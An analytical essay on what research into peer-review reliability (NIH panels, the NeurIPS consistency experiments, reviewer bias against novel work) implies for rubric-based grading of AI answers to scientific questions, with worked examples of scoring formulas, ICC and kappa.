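# What Peer Review Research Implies for Rubric Grading of AI Scientific Answers

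## How peer review and rubric grading work, and how agreement is measured

In peer review, researchers assess the work of others in their field. Funding agencies use it to choose among proposals, and journals use it to choose among papers. Rubric grading comes from schools and universities. An examiner lists the criteria for a good answer in advance and assigns points to each, and whoever marks the answer adds up the points for the criteria it meets. AI developers have adopted rubric grading for scientific questions whose answers a program cannot check by simple comparison. Each question has its own rubric, and a grader, usually another language model, applies it to the AI system's answer.

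Researchers have studied peer review for decades and have repeatedly found that reviewers of the same work often disagree. Rubrics for AI answers are only a few years old. Both procedures turn judgments about scientific work into a number or a decision, so findings about reviewers may also apply to rubric grading. How far they apply depends partly on how each procedure works.

### Grant panels

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a large funder of biomedical research, describes how it reviews proposals in a *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026). At least three members of a panel read each proposal, write critiques and enter preliminary scores from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The panel generally discusses only the half of the proposals with the better average preliminary scores. Every member then votes on each discussed proposal, including members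 who were not assigned to read it closely, and the average of the votes becomes its "overall impact" score.

*Scoring & Summary Statements*, published for applicants by the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), an NIH institute, explains how the overall score is calculated. Members vote privately in whole numbers. The average is rounded to one decimal place and multiplied by ten to give the published score, so an average of 1.34 becomes 13. Reviewers also score separate criteria such as significance, innovation and approach, but each reviewer decides how to weigh them, and the overall score is not their sum or mean. According to NIAID, important research that is not innovative can still earn an exceptional score.

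NIH staff consider the score together with the critiques and the institute's priorities when they draw up a funding plan, and the institute's leadership makes the awards. *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) cut the share of proposals that most panels discuss to 30–35% for the January 2027 round, because NIH had more than 35,000 applications to review. NIH has also proposed to keep the votes but stop releasing the final scores, and to tell applicants only whether their proposal was "most competitive", "competitive" or "not discussed". One reason it gives is that scores are ["estimates with imperfect discriminative ability"]().

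Some funders assess proposals without a discussion among reviewers. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) describes a programme reviewed through the American Institute of Biological Sciences in which three experts score each proposal separately and the average of their scores is the main factor in the decision.

### Journals

At a journal, an editor decides whether to publish a paper. The publisher BioMed Central tells its editors to base decisions on the reviewers' reports and their own reading of the manuscript; in most cases they have at least two reports that broadly agree. *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), does not require journals to send every paper out for review or to follow reviewers' recommendations, favourable or unfavourable. It also lists influences that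 should not sway an editor, including findings that "credibly challenge accepted wisdom".

The procedure therefore leaves panel members and editors some discretion, though they may not use it in practice. A reviewer can give weight to an argument not covered by the review form, and an editor can overrule a report that they think has missed the point.

### Rubrics

A rubric shifts much of that discretion to its author, who decides beforehand what will count. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) define a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing outputs. They distinguish between holistic rubrics, which give one overall judgment, analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions separately, and atomic rubrics, which break quality into yes-or-no statements. Scientific rubrics for AI are often close to atomic,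 although some criteria allow half marks.

For OpenAI's benchmark *FrontierScience* (2026), Wang, Lin and colleagues asked doctoral candidates, postdoctoral researchers and professors to write research problems that would take at least three to five hours to solve. Each problem came with a worked solution and a 10-point rubric, and at least two other experts reviewed it. GPT-5, a language model, receives the answer and the rubric and returns the number of points earned. A more recent benchmark, *FrontierPhysics* (2026), combines expert-written rubrics for each task with global rubrics on general conduct, such as whether the system made things up or checked its results.

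When a grader judges each criterion separately, someone has to combine the verdicts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula:

**Score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total positive weight**

Each criterion's weight is the number of points it carries. Some rubrics also contain criteria with negative weights, which describe faults, and an answer that has the fault "meets" the criterion and loses points. The score is the sum of the weights of all the criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive weights. A score below 0 is set to 0, and a score above 1 is set to 1. For example, a rubric might have three desirable items worth 5, 3 and 2 points and one fault worth −4. An answer that contains the first and third items and has the fault scores (5 + 2 − 4) ÷ 10 = 0.3.

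Developers vary the details, which changes the scores. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) award points for avoiding a fault and divide by the sum of the weights' absolute values. Under that rule, the same answer earns 7 of 14 points, or 0.5. Still, *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes a plain or weighted sum or average of the criterion scores as the default.

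One of the two uses of the resulting score is in benchmarks, where it measures what a finished system can do. Wang and colleagues count an answer as a success if it earns at least 7 of the 10 points, and they report the share of successes over 30 independent trials. A benchmark could instead report the average number of points.

The other use is as a reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way on about 20,000 science questions. A language model wrote the rubrics, with 7 to 20 criteria each, from reference answers to the questions. Each criterion had a label, which the researchers converted to a weight: 1.0 for "essential", 0.7 for "important", 0.3 for "optional" and 0.9 for "pitfall".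 Pitfall criteria were phrased so that an answer gained credit for avoiding the error. During training, the model produced 16 answers to each question, and a grader scored them.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried a looser method, in which the grader sees all the criteria with their labels and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. This is closer to what an NIH reviewer does, because the grader decides how much each criterion matters instead of applying a formula fixed by whoever wrote the rubric.

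### A block on a frictionless slope

A small invented example illustrates the consequences. A block starts from rest at the top of a frictionless slope that is 2.5 metres long and inclined at 30 degrees, so the top is 1.25 metres above the foot. The task is to find the block's speed at the foot, taking gravitational acceleration as 10 m/s².

The author of the rubric had a solution by forces in mind and gave 2 points to each step:

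| Criterion | Points | Solution by forces | Solution by energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolves the forces on the block | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Writes Newton's second law along the slope | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Finds the acceleration (5 m/s²) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Integrates the acceleration to obtain a speed | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Gives the correct final value (5 m/s) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **10** | **10** | **2** |

The second solver uses conservation of energy. Without friction, the potential energy the block loses equals the kinetic energy it gains, so *mgh* = ½*mv*². The mass cancels, and *v* = √(2 × 10 × 1.25) = 5 m/s. The argument is complete, correct and shorter than the other one. The solver never mentions an acceleration because this method doesn't need one, and the formula gives the solution a score of 0.2.

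The energy solution fails on a benchmark with a pass mark of 7 points. An answer that follows the force method correctly until an arithmetic error in the last line earns 8 points and passes, even though its speed is wrong. In training, the energy solution would receive a lower reward than the answer with the wrong speed.

Whether a low mark for the energy solution is defensible depends on the question as well as the rubric. It would be defensible if the question had required Newton's laws, but the question asked only for the speed.

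There are still good reasons to give points for steps. A rubric that checked only the final value would give the energy solution full marks, but it would also give full marks to a lucky guess. Chen and colleagues give "spurious reasoning", in which a model reaches the right answer by a faulty route, as the reason for grading intermediate steps. Partial credit also helps developers find where a system went wrong. The criteria in the slope example are flawed because they were meant to reward correctness but describe only one correct route.

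Real rubrics contain criteria that are tied to a route in this way. In one FrontierScience problem, the solver must derive how a wave's frequency depends on its wavelength in a plasma, a gas of charged particles. According to the problem statement, the solver "need only consider the first two harmonics", meaning the first two terms of an infinite sum. The rubric gives a point for using only those two terms. Read literally, it would deny that point to a solver who correctly kept more of them, although a sensible grader might award it anyway.

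### Reliability and validity

That last possibility shows the difference between a score's reliability and its validity. Reliability is how consistently different graders, or one grader on different occasions, give the same work the same score. Validity is how well the score measures what it is meant to measure, which for a scientific answer is the correctness and quality of the reasoning.

Grading errors can be noise or shared bias. Noise differs from grader to grader, for example because one is tired or another reads a criterion generously. If the errors are independent, averaging the scores of four graders cuts the variance of the noise to a quarter. Shared bias is error that all graders make in the same direction, so averaging does not remove it. If a hundred graders all follow the slope rubric to the letter, each gives the energy solution 2 points when it deserves 10, and their average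 is still 2.

Reliability is far easier to study than validity in peer review. Erosheva and colleagues note that there is no accepted gold standard for checking reviews of proposals or papers. Some researchers use later publications and citations as a substitute, but others object that these counts do not track novelty and rigour. Low agreement is also ambiguous, because an editor may deliberately pick reviewers with different expertise to get different opinions. A question in elementary mechanics has a known answer, so the validity of its rubric can be checked directly. Research-level questions fall somewhere between elementary mechanics and peer review.

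### Two measures of agreement

For scores on a scale, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the works graded:

**ICC = variance between works ÷ (variance between works + variance between graders of the same work)**

Suppose two graders score three answers. The first answer gets 2 and 4, the second 7 and 5, and the third 8 and 10. The scores in each pair differ by 2 points, so the variance within each pair is 2. The pairs average 3, 6 and 9, and the variance of these averages is 9. Grader disagreement still contributes 1 to that 9, because averaging two scores halves the graders' variance from 2 to 1. Subtracting that 1 leaves a variance of 8 between answers, so the ICC is 8 ÷ (8 + 2) = 0.8.

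This figure is the reliability of a single grader's score. If the decision uses the average of both graders' scores, the noise term is 1 instead of 2, and the ICC rises to 8 ÷ 9, or about 0.89. Published figures are hard to compare unless the reader knows which version the researchers used. By a rule of thumb from psychological assessment, values below 0.4 are poor and values of 0.75 or more are excellent. Erosheva and colleagues cite this rule but warn that it should be used with discretion.

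The ICC also depends on how much the works vary. If the three answers had received 5 and 7, 7 and 5, and 5 and 7, the graders would be as far apart as before, but the estimated ICC would be zero because all three answers would average 6. Erosheva and colleagues warn that when a study covers only the best proposals, a zero of this kind should not be taken as evidence that reviewers' scores are arbitrary. They add that with two or three reviewers per proposal, standard methods can return an estimate of exactly zero even when the true value is higher.

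For verdicts such as "met" and "not met", researchers often use Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen. It corrects the raw rate of agreement for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

**Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

Suppose two graders check one criterion in 100 answers. Both say "met" for 85 answers and "not met" for 5, and they disagree on the remaining 10, with each grader saying "met" for five of them. They agree on 90% of the answers. Each grader says "met" 90 times in 100, and two people who did that at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the answers. Kappa adjusts for this chance agreement, so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Here it is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each grader had instead said "met" for half of the answers, the same 90% agreement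 would give a kappa of 0.8.

Neither measure can detect the error in the slope example. If two graders follow the rubric exactly when marking the solution by forces, the solution by energy and a blank page, both give scores of 10, 2 and 0. The ICC and the kappa over their verdicts on the individual criteria are then both 1, even though the scores should have been 10, 10 and 0.

Mahmoud and colleagues draw a related distinction in their work on training. In some cases, a weak grader credits a criterion that stronger graders reject. In others, strong graders who follow the rubric prefer an answer that strong graders without a rubric rate as worse. A better grader can fix the first problem, but the second can persist no matter how carefully the grader reads.

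Rubrics for scientific answers raise two questions. Do graders who apply the same rubric to the same answer agree? And is the score they agree on right when the rubric's author did not foresee the answer?

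## Repeat reviews of the same papers and proposals

Researchers test the reliability of peer review by having different reviewers judge the same paper or proposal. Some repeat the whole review process with new reviewers and count how often the decision changes. Others collect several scores for each submission and measure how well they agree, using an intraclass correlation (ICC) or a kappa.

### A second review of 150 proposals

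Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon published an early test in *Science* in 1981, using proposals to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a public funder of research. *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review* (Harnad, 1985) describes the design. The researchers took 150 proposals on which NSF had recently decided, 25 funded and 25 unfunded from each of chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. Through a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, they sent the proposals to new reviewers, who rated them by mail, as NSF's reviewers had. Both rounds averaged between three and four reviewers per proposal.

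In each field, Cole and colleagues ranked the 50 proposals by their average NSF rating and again by their average rating from the new reviewers. The two rankings placed 25% of the proposals in opposite halves. Two unrelated rankings would do so for about half of the proposals, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. The researchers concluded that a proposal's fate depended about half on the proposal and its investigator, and about half on the "luck of the reviewer draw".

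Harnad considers "reversal" too strong a word. NSF's programme directors read the reviewers' comments as well as their ratings, and in economics they also had a panel's advice, which the experiment did not repeat. Half the proposals in the experiment had won funding, whereas the three programmes had funded 36 to 41% of new proposals in 1975. No director made a decision from the second set of reviews, so the experiment compared only rankings.

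He also argues that the count of reversals adds no information beyond the correlations between the two sets of average ratings, which were 0.60, 0.66 and 0.62. A short calculation supports him. If both sets of averages follow a normal distribution with correlation *r*, the share of proposals that fall in the top half of one set and the bottom half of the other is arccos(*r*) ÷ π. Correlations of 0.60 to 0.66 give a share of 27 to 30%, close to the 25% that the researchers counted.

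Single reviewers' ratings agree less than these averages do. Erosheva and colleagues tabulate earlier studies of grant review. In one, an analysis of 150 NSF proposals, the reliability of a single reviewer's rating was between 0.18 and 0.37, and the reliability of an average of about four reviewers' ratings was between 0.48 and 0.68.

### Forty-three reviewers and 25 applications

The study that critics of grant review cite most readily is *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018). It copied NIH's review procedure and had 43 reviewers assess 25 real applications, which produced 83 ratings, or about three per application. It found no agreement among the ratings, with an estimated ICC of 0 (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.14). The reviewers also did not agree on the applications' quality in their written critiques.

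Pier and colleagues also compared the number of strengths and weaknesses in each critique with the reviewer's score. All the reviewers had the same instructions, but they gave different scores for the same number of strengths and weaknesses. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) quotes one of the researchers as saying that each reviewer was nevertheless consistent. For example, one reviewer might regularly give a 2 to applications with three weaknesses, while a colleague regularly gives them a 4.

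Two reviewers could therefore notice the same faults and still disagree about the score. Counting weaknesses is crude because one fatal flaw matters more than five small ones, so some of the mismatch may reflect differences in severity. Even so, the finding identifies a source of disagreement that a rubric with fixed weights can remove, whether or not the weights are good.

### Agreement among strong proposals only

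NIH had already funded all 25 applications in this study on their first or second submission. Erosheva and colleagues estimate that these came from roughly the top 18% of applications, a range narrow enough to lower the ICC.

A small example shows by how much. Suppose six proposals deserve scores of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on the NIH scale, where 1 is best. The variance of these six numbers is 3.5. Suppose also that reviewers make errors with a variance of 6.5. The ICC for a single reviewer is then:

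**3.5 ÷ (3.5 + 6.5) = 0.35**

Now keep only the three best proposals, which deserve 2, 3 and 4. Their variance is 1, and the reviewers make the same errors as before:

**1 ÷ (1 + 6.5) = 0.13**

The reviewers are no worse at their job, but the ICC has fallen by more than half.

Erosheva and colleagues found this pattern in real scores for 2,076 NIH applications and 72 proposals reviewed through the American Institute of Biological Sciences. Both sets covered the full range of quality. A single reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.34 at NIH and 0.37 at the Institute, and the average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of 0.61 and 0.64. When the researchers kept only about the top 70% of proposals, the estimated reliability fell to zero in both sets.

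Reviewers whose scores are closer together can still have a lower ICC. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four funders in Norway, all on a scale from 1 to 7. A reviewer's score differed from the application's mean score by an average of 0.54 points at the Foundation Dam and 1.00 points at the Kavli Trust. But the ICC for a single reviewer was lower at the Foundation Dam (0.18) than at the Kavli Trust (0.26). An ICC compares the differences between reviewers of the same application with the differences between applications, and both were smaller at the Foundation Dam.

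Restricted range may not fully explain why Pier and colleagues obtained a zero for agreement, but it undermines some readers' claim that the zero proves peer review is arbitrary. Erosheva and colleagues used the same scores to pick out the top proposals and to measure agreement on them, which lowers the estimate more than selection on separate evidence would. In Pier and colleagues' study, NIH had chosen the 25 applications using earlier reviews and the 43 reviewers scored them afresh, so some real differences in merit should have remained.

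A funder also makes its hardest choices among strong proposals, so poor agreement there matters in practice. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that, with a hypothetical funding threshold, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81 to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Erosheva and colleagues reply that funders ask reviewers to place each proposal on a scale meant for every possible application. Reviewers might make finer distinctions if they compared only the strong proposals with one another.

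### What discussion adds

In *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) had mock panels review the same applications to test whether discussion corrects individual errors. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for less agreement than expected by chance.

*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports that alpha among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between panels. Discussion brought members of the same panel closer together, but different panels moved towards different scores.

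The small drop from 0.08 to −0.05 is not good evidence that discussion makes panels diverge. Both values are close to zero, and the 25 applications were again ones that NIH had funded. The contrast between 0.67 and −0.05 is much harder to dismiss. Once reviewers have talked, their scores are no longer independent, so close agreement among them is weak evidence of what another group would decide. Testing whether a score is reproducible requires comparing reviewers who have not conferred with each other.

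Panel discussion often doesn't change the funding decision. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves only 10 to 13% of proposals across the funding line.

*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports much better agreement in a large European Union scheme, where about three experts assess each proposal and then hold a consensus meeting. Agreement was very high even among the independent assessments. The researchers suggest that the generally high quality of the proposals may partly explain this. If most proposals score well, reviewers can give similar scores without agreeing on which proposals are best, as at the Foundation Dam. The researchers also warn that differences in procedure and statistics make their results hard to compare with those of other studies.

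### The NeurIPS experiments

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference, has twice repeated its entire review process for about a tenth of its submissions. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran the first experiment as the conference's programme chairs in 2014. As Cortes and Lawrence (2021) explain in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, they divided the reviewers at random into two groups and split the area chairs, who oversee the reviews, so that both groups had suitable expertise. Each paper had at least three reviewers in each group. The two committees completed their work on 166 papers:

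| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Committee 2 accepted** | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| **Committee 2 rejected** | 21 | 101 | 122 |
| **Total** | 43 | 123 | 166 |

The committees disagreed on 22 + 21 = 43 papers, or 26%. To see how much better than chance this is, suppose each committee had accepted the same number of papers but picked them at random. Both would accept a given paper with probability 43/166 × 44/166 = 0.07, and both would reject it with probability 123/166 × 122/166 = 0.54. They would agree on 61% of the papers and disagree on 39%. The observed agreement was 74%, so:

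**Kappa = (0.741 − 0.613) ÷ (1 − 0.613) = 0.33**

The public discussion focused on the accepted papers, where the result looks worse. Committee 2 rejected 21 of the 43 papers that Committee 1 accepted, and Committee 1 rejected 22 of the 44 that Committee 2 accepted. About half of the acceptances would have changed with a different committee. The committees agreed far more often on rejections, partly because they rejected most papers.

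Some accounts say that 57% of acceptances would have changed. That figure comes from *the nips experiment*, a blog post that Price (2014) wrote shortly after the conference. Price knew that the committees had disagreed on 43 papers but did not have the full table, so he assumed that each committee had met its target of accepting 22.5%, which would be 37 or 38 of the 166 papers. On that assumption, the other committee rejected 21 of 37 acceptances, or 22 of 38, which is about 57%. *The NIPS Experiment* (2014), on the blog Computational Complexity, repeats his analysis and estimates that both committees accepted about 16 papers. The committees actually accepted 43 and 44 papers, including 22 that both accepted. The difference matters less than it seems to, because Cortes and Lawrence calculate that with so few accepted papers, the share that a second committee would keep could be anywhere from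 about 38% to 64%.

#### Shared and personal judgments

Cortes and Lawrence also used about 6,000 scores from the whole conference to estimate where disagreement came from. They divided each score into three parts:

**Score = quality that all reviewers see + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of the paper**

The variance had three parts: 1.28 from shared quality, 0.24 from general leniency, and 1.27 from opinions that one reviewer had about one paper and that other reviewers did not share. Leniency accounted for only about 9% of the total. With leniency removed, shared quality made up 1.28 ÷ (1.28 + 1.27), or 50%, of the variance.

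They regard this as consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores. But 50% is the expected correlation between two single reviewers. Averaging three reviewers' scores cuts the variance of personal opinion to a third, so under the same model the committees' averages should correlate at 1.28 ÷ (1.28 + 0.42), or about 0.75. The observed value is about three standard errors lower. The researchers' simulation also overestimated how many acceptances would survive a second review, predicting 61 to 63% when about 50% did, although they note that this gap is within statistical error.

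A likely reason is that reviewers in a committee discussed the papers and adjusted their scores. The model would then wrongly count their consensus as quality that everyone could see. The mock NIH panels similarly reached agreement that other panels did not share.

#### The 2021 experiment

In 2021 the conference's programme chairs repeated the test on a larger scale. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports results for 882 papers. The chairs assigned each paper twice the usual number of reviewers and divided the reviewers at random between two copies. The reviewers did not know that a second copy existed, whereas in 2014 the area chairs had known which papers were duplicates.

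| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 26% | 23% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 39% | 35% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Acceptances that the other committee reversed | 49% | 51% |
| Rejections that the other committee reversed | 18% | 15% |

The results give no sign that the conference's reviews became more random between the two experiments, although many researchers believed they had and the conference had grown more than fivefold.

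The committees agreed less when they had to be more selective. One chose 29 papers and the other 25 for oral presentations or "spotlights", the two highest categories, and only three papers were on both lists, which is barely better than chance. This fits the finding from grant review that reviewers separate weak work from the rest more reliably than they rank strong work. The researchers add that choosing papers to highlight involves considerations such as interest to a broad audience, which may be more subjective than quality.

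Beygelzimer and colleagues then showed chairs the other committee's reviews and asked why the decisions had differed. They received answers for 99 of the 203 disputed papers. In 48% of responses, the chairs said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in only 7% they thought the other committee had been right. The disagreement rate falls from 23% to 16% if papers that one committee marked as marginal are counted as agreements.

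In some disagreements, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or closely related earlier work that the other had missed, so the committees differed in information rather than taste. In 24 cases, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous, so unanimity among a handful of reviewers did not guarantee that others would agree.

For 50 papers, the authors replied to reviewers only on the copy with the higher scores, although the chairs had asked them to treat the two sets of reviews independently. The committees therefore did not always judge exactly the same material, which may have affected the figures.

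### Scores and later citations

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence checked whether papers with higher review scores had received more citations. They found almost no relationship among the 414 accepted papers, where the correlation between average score and the logarithm of citations was 0.05, with a standard error of about the same size. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers. Among these, the correlation was 0.22, which is weak but clearly above zero.

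The researchers conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Restricted range weakens the second half of that conclusion. The conference used the scores to choose papers, so the accepted papers have similar scores, and a narrow range lowers a correlation just as it lowers an ICC. The rejected papers may also be a biased sample, since the researchers could follow only those that had appeared somewhere under a similar title. Still, some rejections look like mistakes in hindsight. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

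Other scores correlated more strongly with the citations of accepted papers than the overall rating did. The correlation was 0.16 for reviewers' answers about whether a paper might have a major impact, and 0.25, the highest, for their confidence in their own reviews. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, and that clear papers also attract more citations.

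Citations don't measure correctness, but the comparison suggests that one overall score combined several qualities that reviewers could have rated separately. Cortes and Lawrence recommend that reviewers score clarity, rigour, significance and originality separately, and that the committee decide how to combine the scores. This would make review somewhat more like grading with an analytic rubric.

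### Journals

Agreement between journal reviewers is also low. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 70 estimates of agreement from 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average was 0.34 for ICCs and squared correlations, and 0.17 for kappa. The 0.34 average is almost the same as the reliability of a single reviewer in the NIH and Institute data. The average kappa is about half that of the NeurIPS experiments, but the two are not directly comparable because journal studies generally compare individual reviewers' recommendations, while NeurIPS compared the decisions of committees that had each combined several reviews.

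*Publishing Without Journals* (2026) recounts an experiment in which researchers resubmitted published papers to the same journals that had published them. Only three of 38 editors and reviewers noticed. Nine papers went on to a full review, and the journals rejected eight of them, mostly for "serious methodological flaws". Nine papers are too few to reliably estimate how often journals would reject papers they had already published. The result also doesn't show which verdict was mistaken, because the first reviewers could have missed real flaws.

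### New evidence from 2026

No conference appears to have repeated the NeurIPS experiment since 2021. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, describes the two experiments as the only direct measurements of how a conference's decisions would change with new reviewers. He instead estimated this from 134,912 public reviews from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large machine learning conference. He simulated two committees for each paper, using the spread of scores in each year from 2017 to 2025. The simulated committees disagreed on 20 to 25% of papers, with no robust trend over time.

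Huang checked the method against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. For papers that received a decision, it predicted 21.9% disagreement with four reviewers per committee, but the actual figure was 26.6%. His ICLR figures are therefore probably somewhat low. His explanation, which also fits the 2014 scores, is that the public scores date from after the discussion, so the model counts some of the agreement reviewers reached by talking as paper quality.

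The Norwegian study is the largest recent source of evidence on grants, although it is an analysis of existing reviews, not an experiment. Across the four funders, the ICC ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 for a single reviewer and from 0.50 to 0.65 for the average of an application's reviewers. Several of the predictions that Hesselberg and colleagues had registered in advance were wrong. For example, they expected reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject to agree more than general panel members, but these experts disagreed by about 15% more.

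They also examined why the amount of disagreement varied. Only 3% of the variation came from reviewers who habitually scored far from their colleagues. Much more of it was specific to the application or had no explanation in the data. Together with the small share attributed to leniency at NeurIPS, this suggests that most disagreement does not come from some reviewers being generally harsher than others. It also calls for caution in interpreting how differently the NIH reviewers turned weaknesses into scores. Most of them rated only about two applications each, too few to show whether the differences were stable habits.

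### Disagreement between different experts

Harnad objects to equating disagreement with randomness, and argues that some disagreement is informative and even essential to science. For example, an editor might send a clinical trial to a statistician, who sees that the sample is too small, and a physician, who sees that the treatment would matter to patients. Their scores differ for good reasons, and the editor learns more than they would have from two statisticians. The greater disagreement among the Norwegian experts is compatible with this view.

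The argument works better for individual reviewers than for committees. If every committee had a similar mix of expertise, the differences within committees should largely cancel out and their decisions should match. In each experiment, NeurIPS drew both committees from the same pool, yet each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. With only three or four reviewers per paper, though, two committees will not have exactly the same mix. Hesselberg and colleagues accept that disagreement can be useful, but compare it to a thermometer whose readings differ by 3 °C from one moment to the next, which nobody could rely on however good the reasons for the variation.

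The argument is even weaker for questions with a definite answer. Two experts may reasonably differ on whether a project is important, but if they disagree about whether a proof is valid, one of them is wrong. Each may still notice errors that the other misses.

### Which reviewer was right

A repeat review can show that two verdicts differ, but not which was correct. If a paper had a single right outcome and the NeurIPS committees split on it, at least one committee was wrong. The survey of chairs could not identify which, because most chairs who saw a real disagreement sided with their own committee.

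Agreement does not prove correctness either, as the slope rubric showed. Langford points out in *The NIPS experiment* that a conference could eliminate disagreement by accepting papers according to a checksum, a number computed from a file.

The two committees in 2014 agreed on 101 rejections. If both rejected a sound paper because of a shared bias, such as a distrust of novel methods, that rejection still counts as a success in the table. Lawrence concludes in *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* that when reviewers make errors, inconsistent errors are better than consistent ones. A paper that one committee wrongly rejects may succeed with another, and Cortes and Lawrence found that 427 of the rejected papers later appeared at other venues. But if every grader follows the same rubric exactly, a correct answer that the rubric fails to credit has no second chance.

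## Experiments and records on how reviewers treat novel and risky work

Scientists have complained for decades that peer review favours conventional projects. Repeat reviews would not reveal this bias, because the new reviewers would share it. To test the complaint, researchers need records of both accepted and rejected work, and a measure of novelty that does not depend on reviewers' opinions. They also have to tell whether reviewers dislike novelty or weak ideas, which is the hardest part because nobody knows what a rejected project would have achieved.

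### Novel proposals under random assignment

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, came closest to testing the complaint by experiment. They worked with a US medical school that was seeking research ideas on an endocrine disease. Individual scientists submitted 150 short proposals, with $2,500 prizes for the best 12 and the chance of a larger grant later. The researchers recruited 142 members of the school's faculty, only some of whom had published on the disease, and gave each a random set of 15 proposals, for a total of 2,130 evaluations. Evaluators and applicants did not know each other's names, and the evaluators did not confer. Each evaluator rated every assigned proposal from 1 to 10 on its likely impact on patients, care or research.

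To measure novelty, a professional librarian tagged each proposal with Medical Subject Headings, the standard keywords that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index papers. The researchers then listed every possible pair of a proposal's keywords and looked for each pair in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers:

**Novelty = keyword pairs that no earlier paper had combined ÷ all keyword pairs in the proposal**

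The measure treats innovation as a new combination of existing ideas, so a proposal's novelty is the share of its keyword pairs that are new to PubMed. A proposal with 12 keywords, about the average, has 12 × 11 ÷ 2 = 66 pairs. If 6 of those pairs are new, its novelty is 6 ÷ 66, or 9%. For the analysis, the researchers converted each proposal's share into a percentile rank.

Among the less novel proposals, slightly more novel ones scored higher, but the most novel fifth of all proposals scored markedly lower. A straight line fitted to the scores falls by about 2.7 points, or roughly one standard deviation, from the least to the most novel proposals.

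This estimate is less secure than the random assignment suggests. The study assigned reviewers at random, but it could not assign novelty, and novel proposals may differ from others in topic, quality or the author's record. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but they had the necessary data only for proposals from inside the university, which left 689 of the 2,130 pairs. At about 14 reviews each, that is some 50 proposals, of which perhaps ten are in the most novel fifth. Without the adjustments, the relationship nearly disappears. The simple correlation between novelty and score was −0.03, which corresponds to a drop of about 0.3 points across the whole range of novelty.

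Boudreau and colleagues reply that adding further controls barely changed the estimate, and that their controls explain almost as much of the variation in scores as a separate term for every proposal would. That is only partly reassuring, since a long list of controls can closely fit the average scores of 50 proposals and still leave out something important. The shape of the result also changed between versions. An earlier draft, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), used the same 2,130 pairs but described a uniform penalty, with each additional standard deviation of novelty lowering a proposal's ranking by 4.5 percentile points.

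### Harsher scores from closer experts

Another result is firmer, because chance did decide how close each evaluator's expertise was to the proposal. The researchers measured closeness by comparing the proposal's keywords with those of the evaluator's own papers. Evaluators whose work was furthest from the proposal scored it about one point higher than those whose work was closest. Evaluators who had never published on the disease gave scores 0.37 points higher than those who had. The experiment found a difference in the level of the scores but not in their spread, whereas the Norwegian study of grant reviews found that experts on the subject disagreed more with each other.

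Boudreau and colleagues used these patterns to test several explanations for the low scores. One is self-interest, since evaluators might mark down rivals or defend established ideas in their own field. If so, they should have marked down novel proposals close to their own work the most. The study found no such effect, and senior evaluators behaved like junior ones. However, the estimate for novel and close proposals was −0.38 with a standard error of 1.06, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

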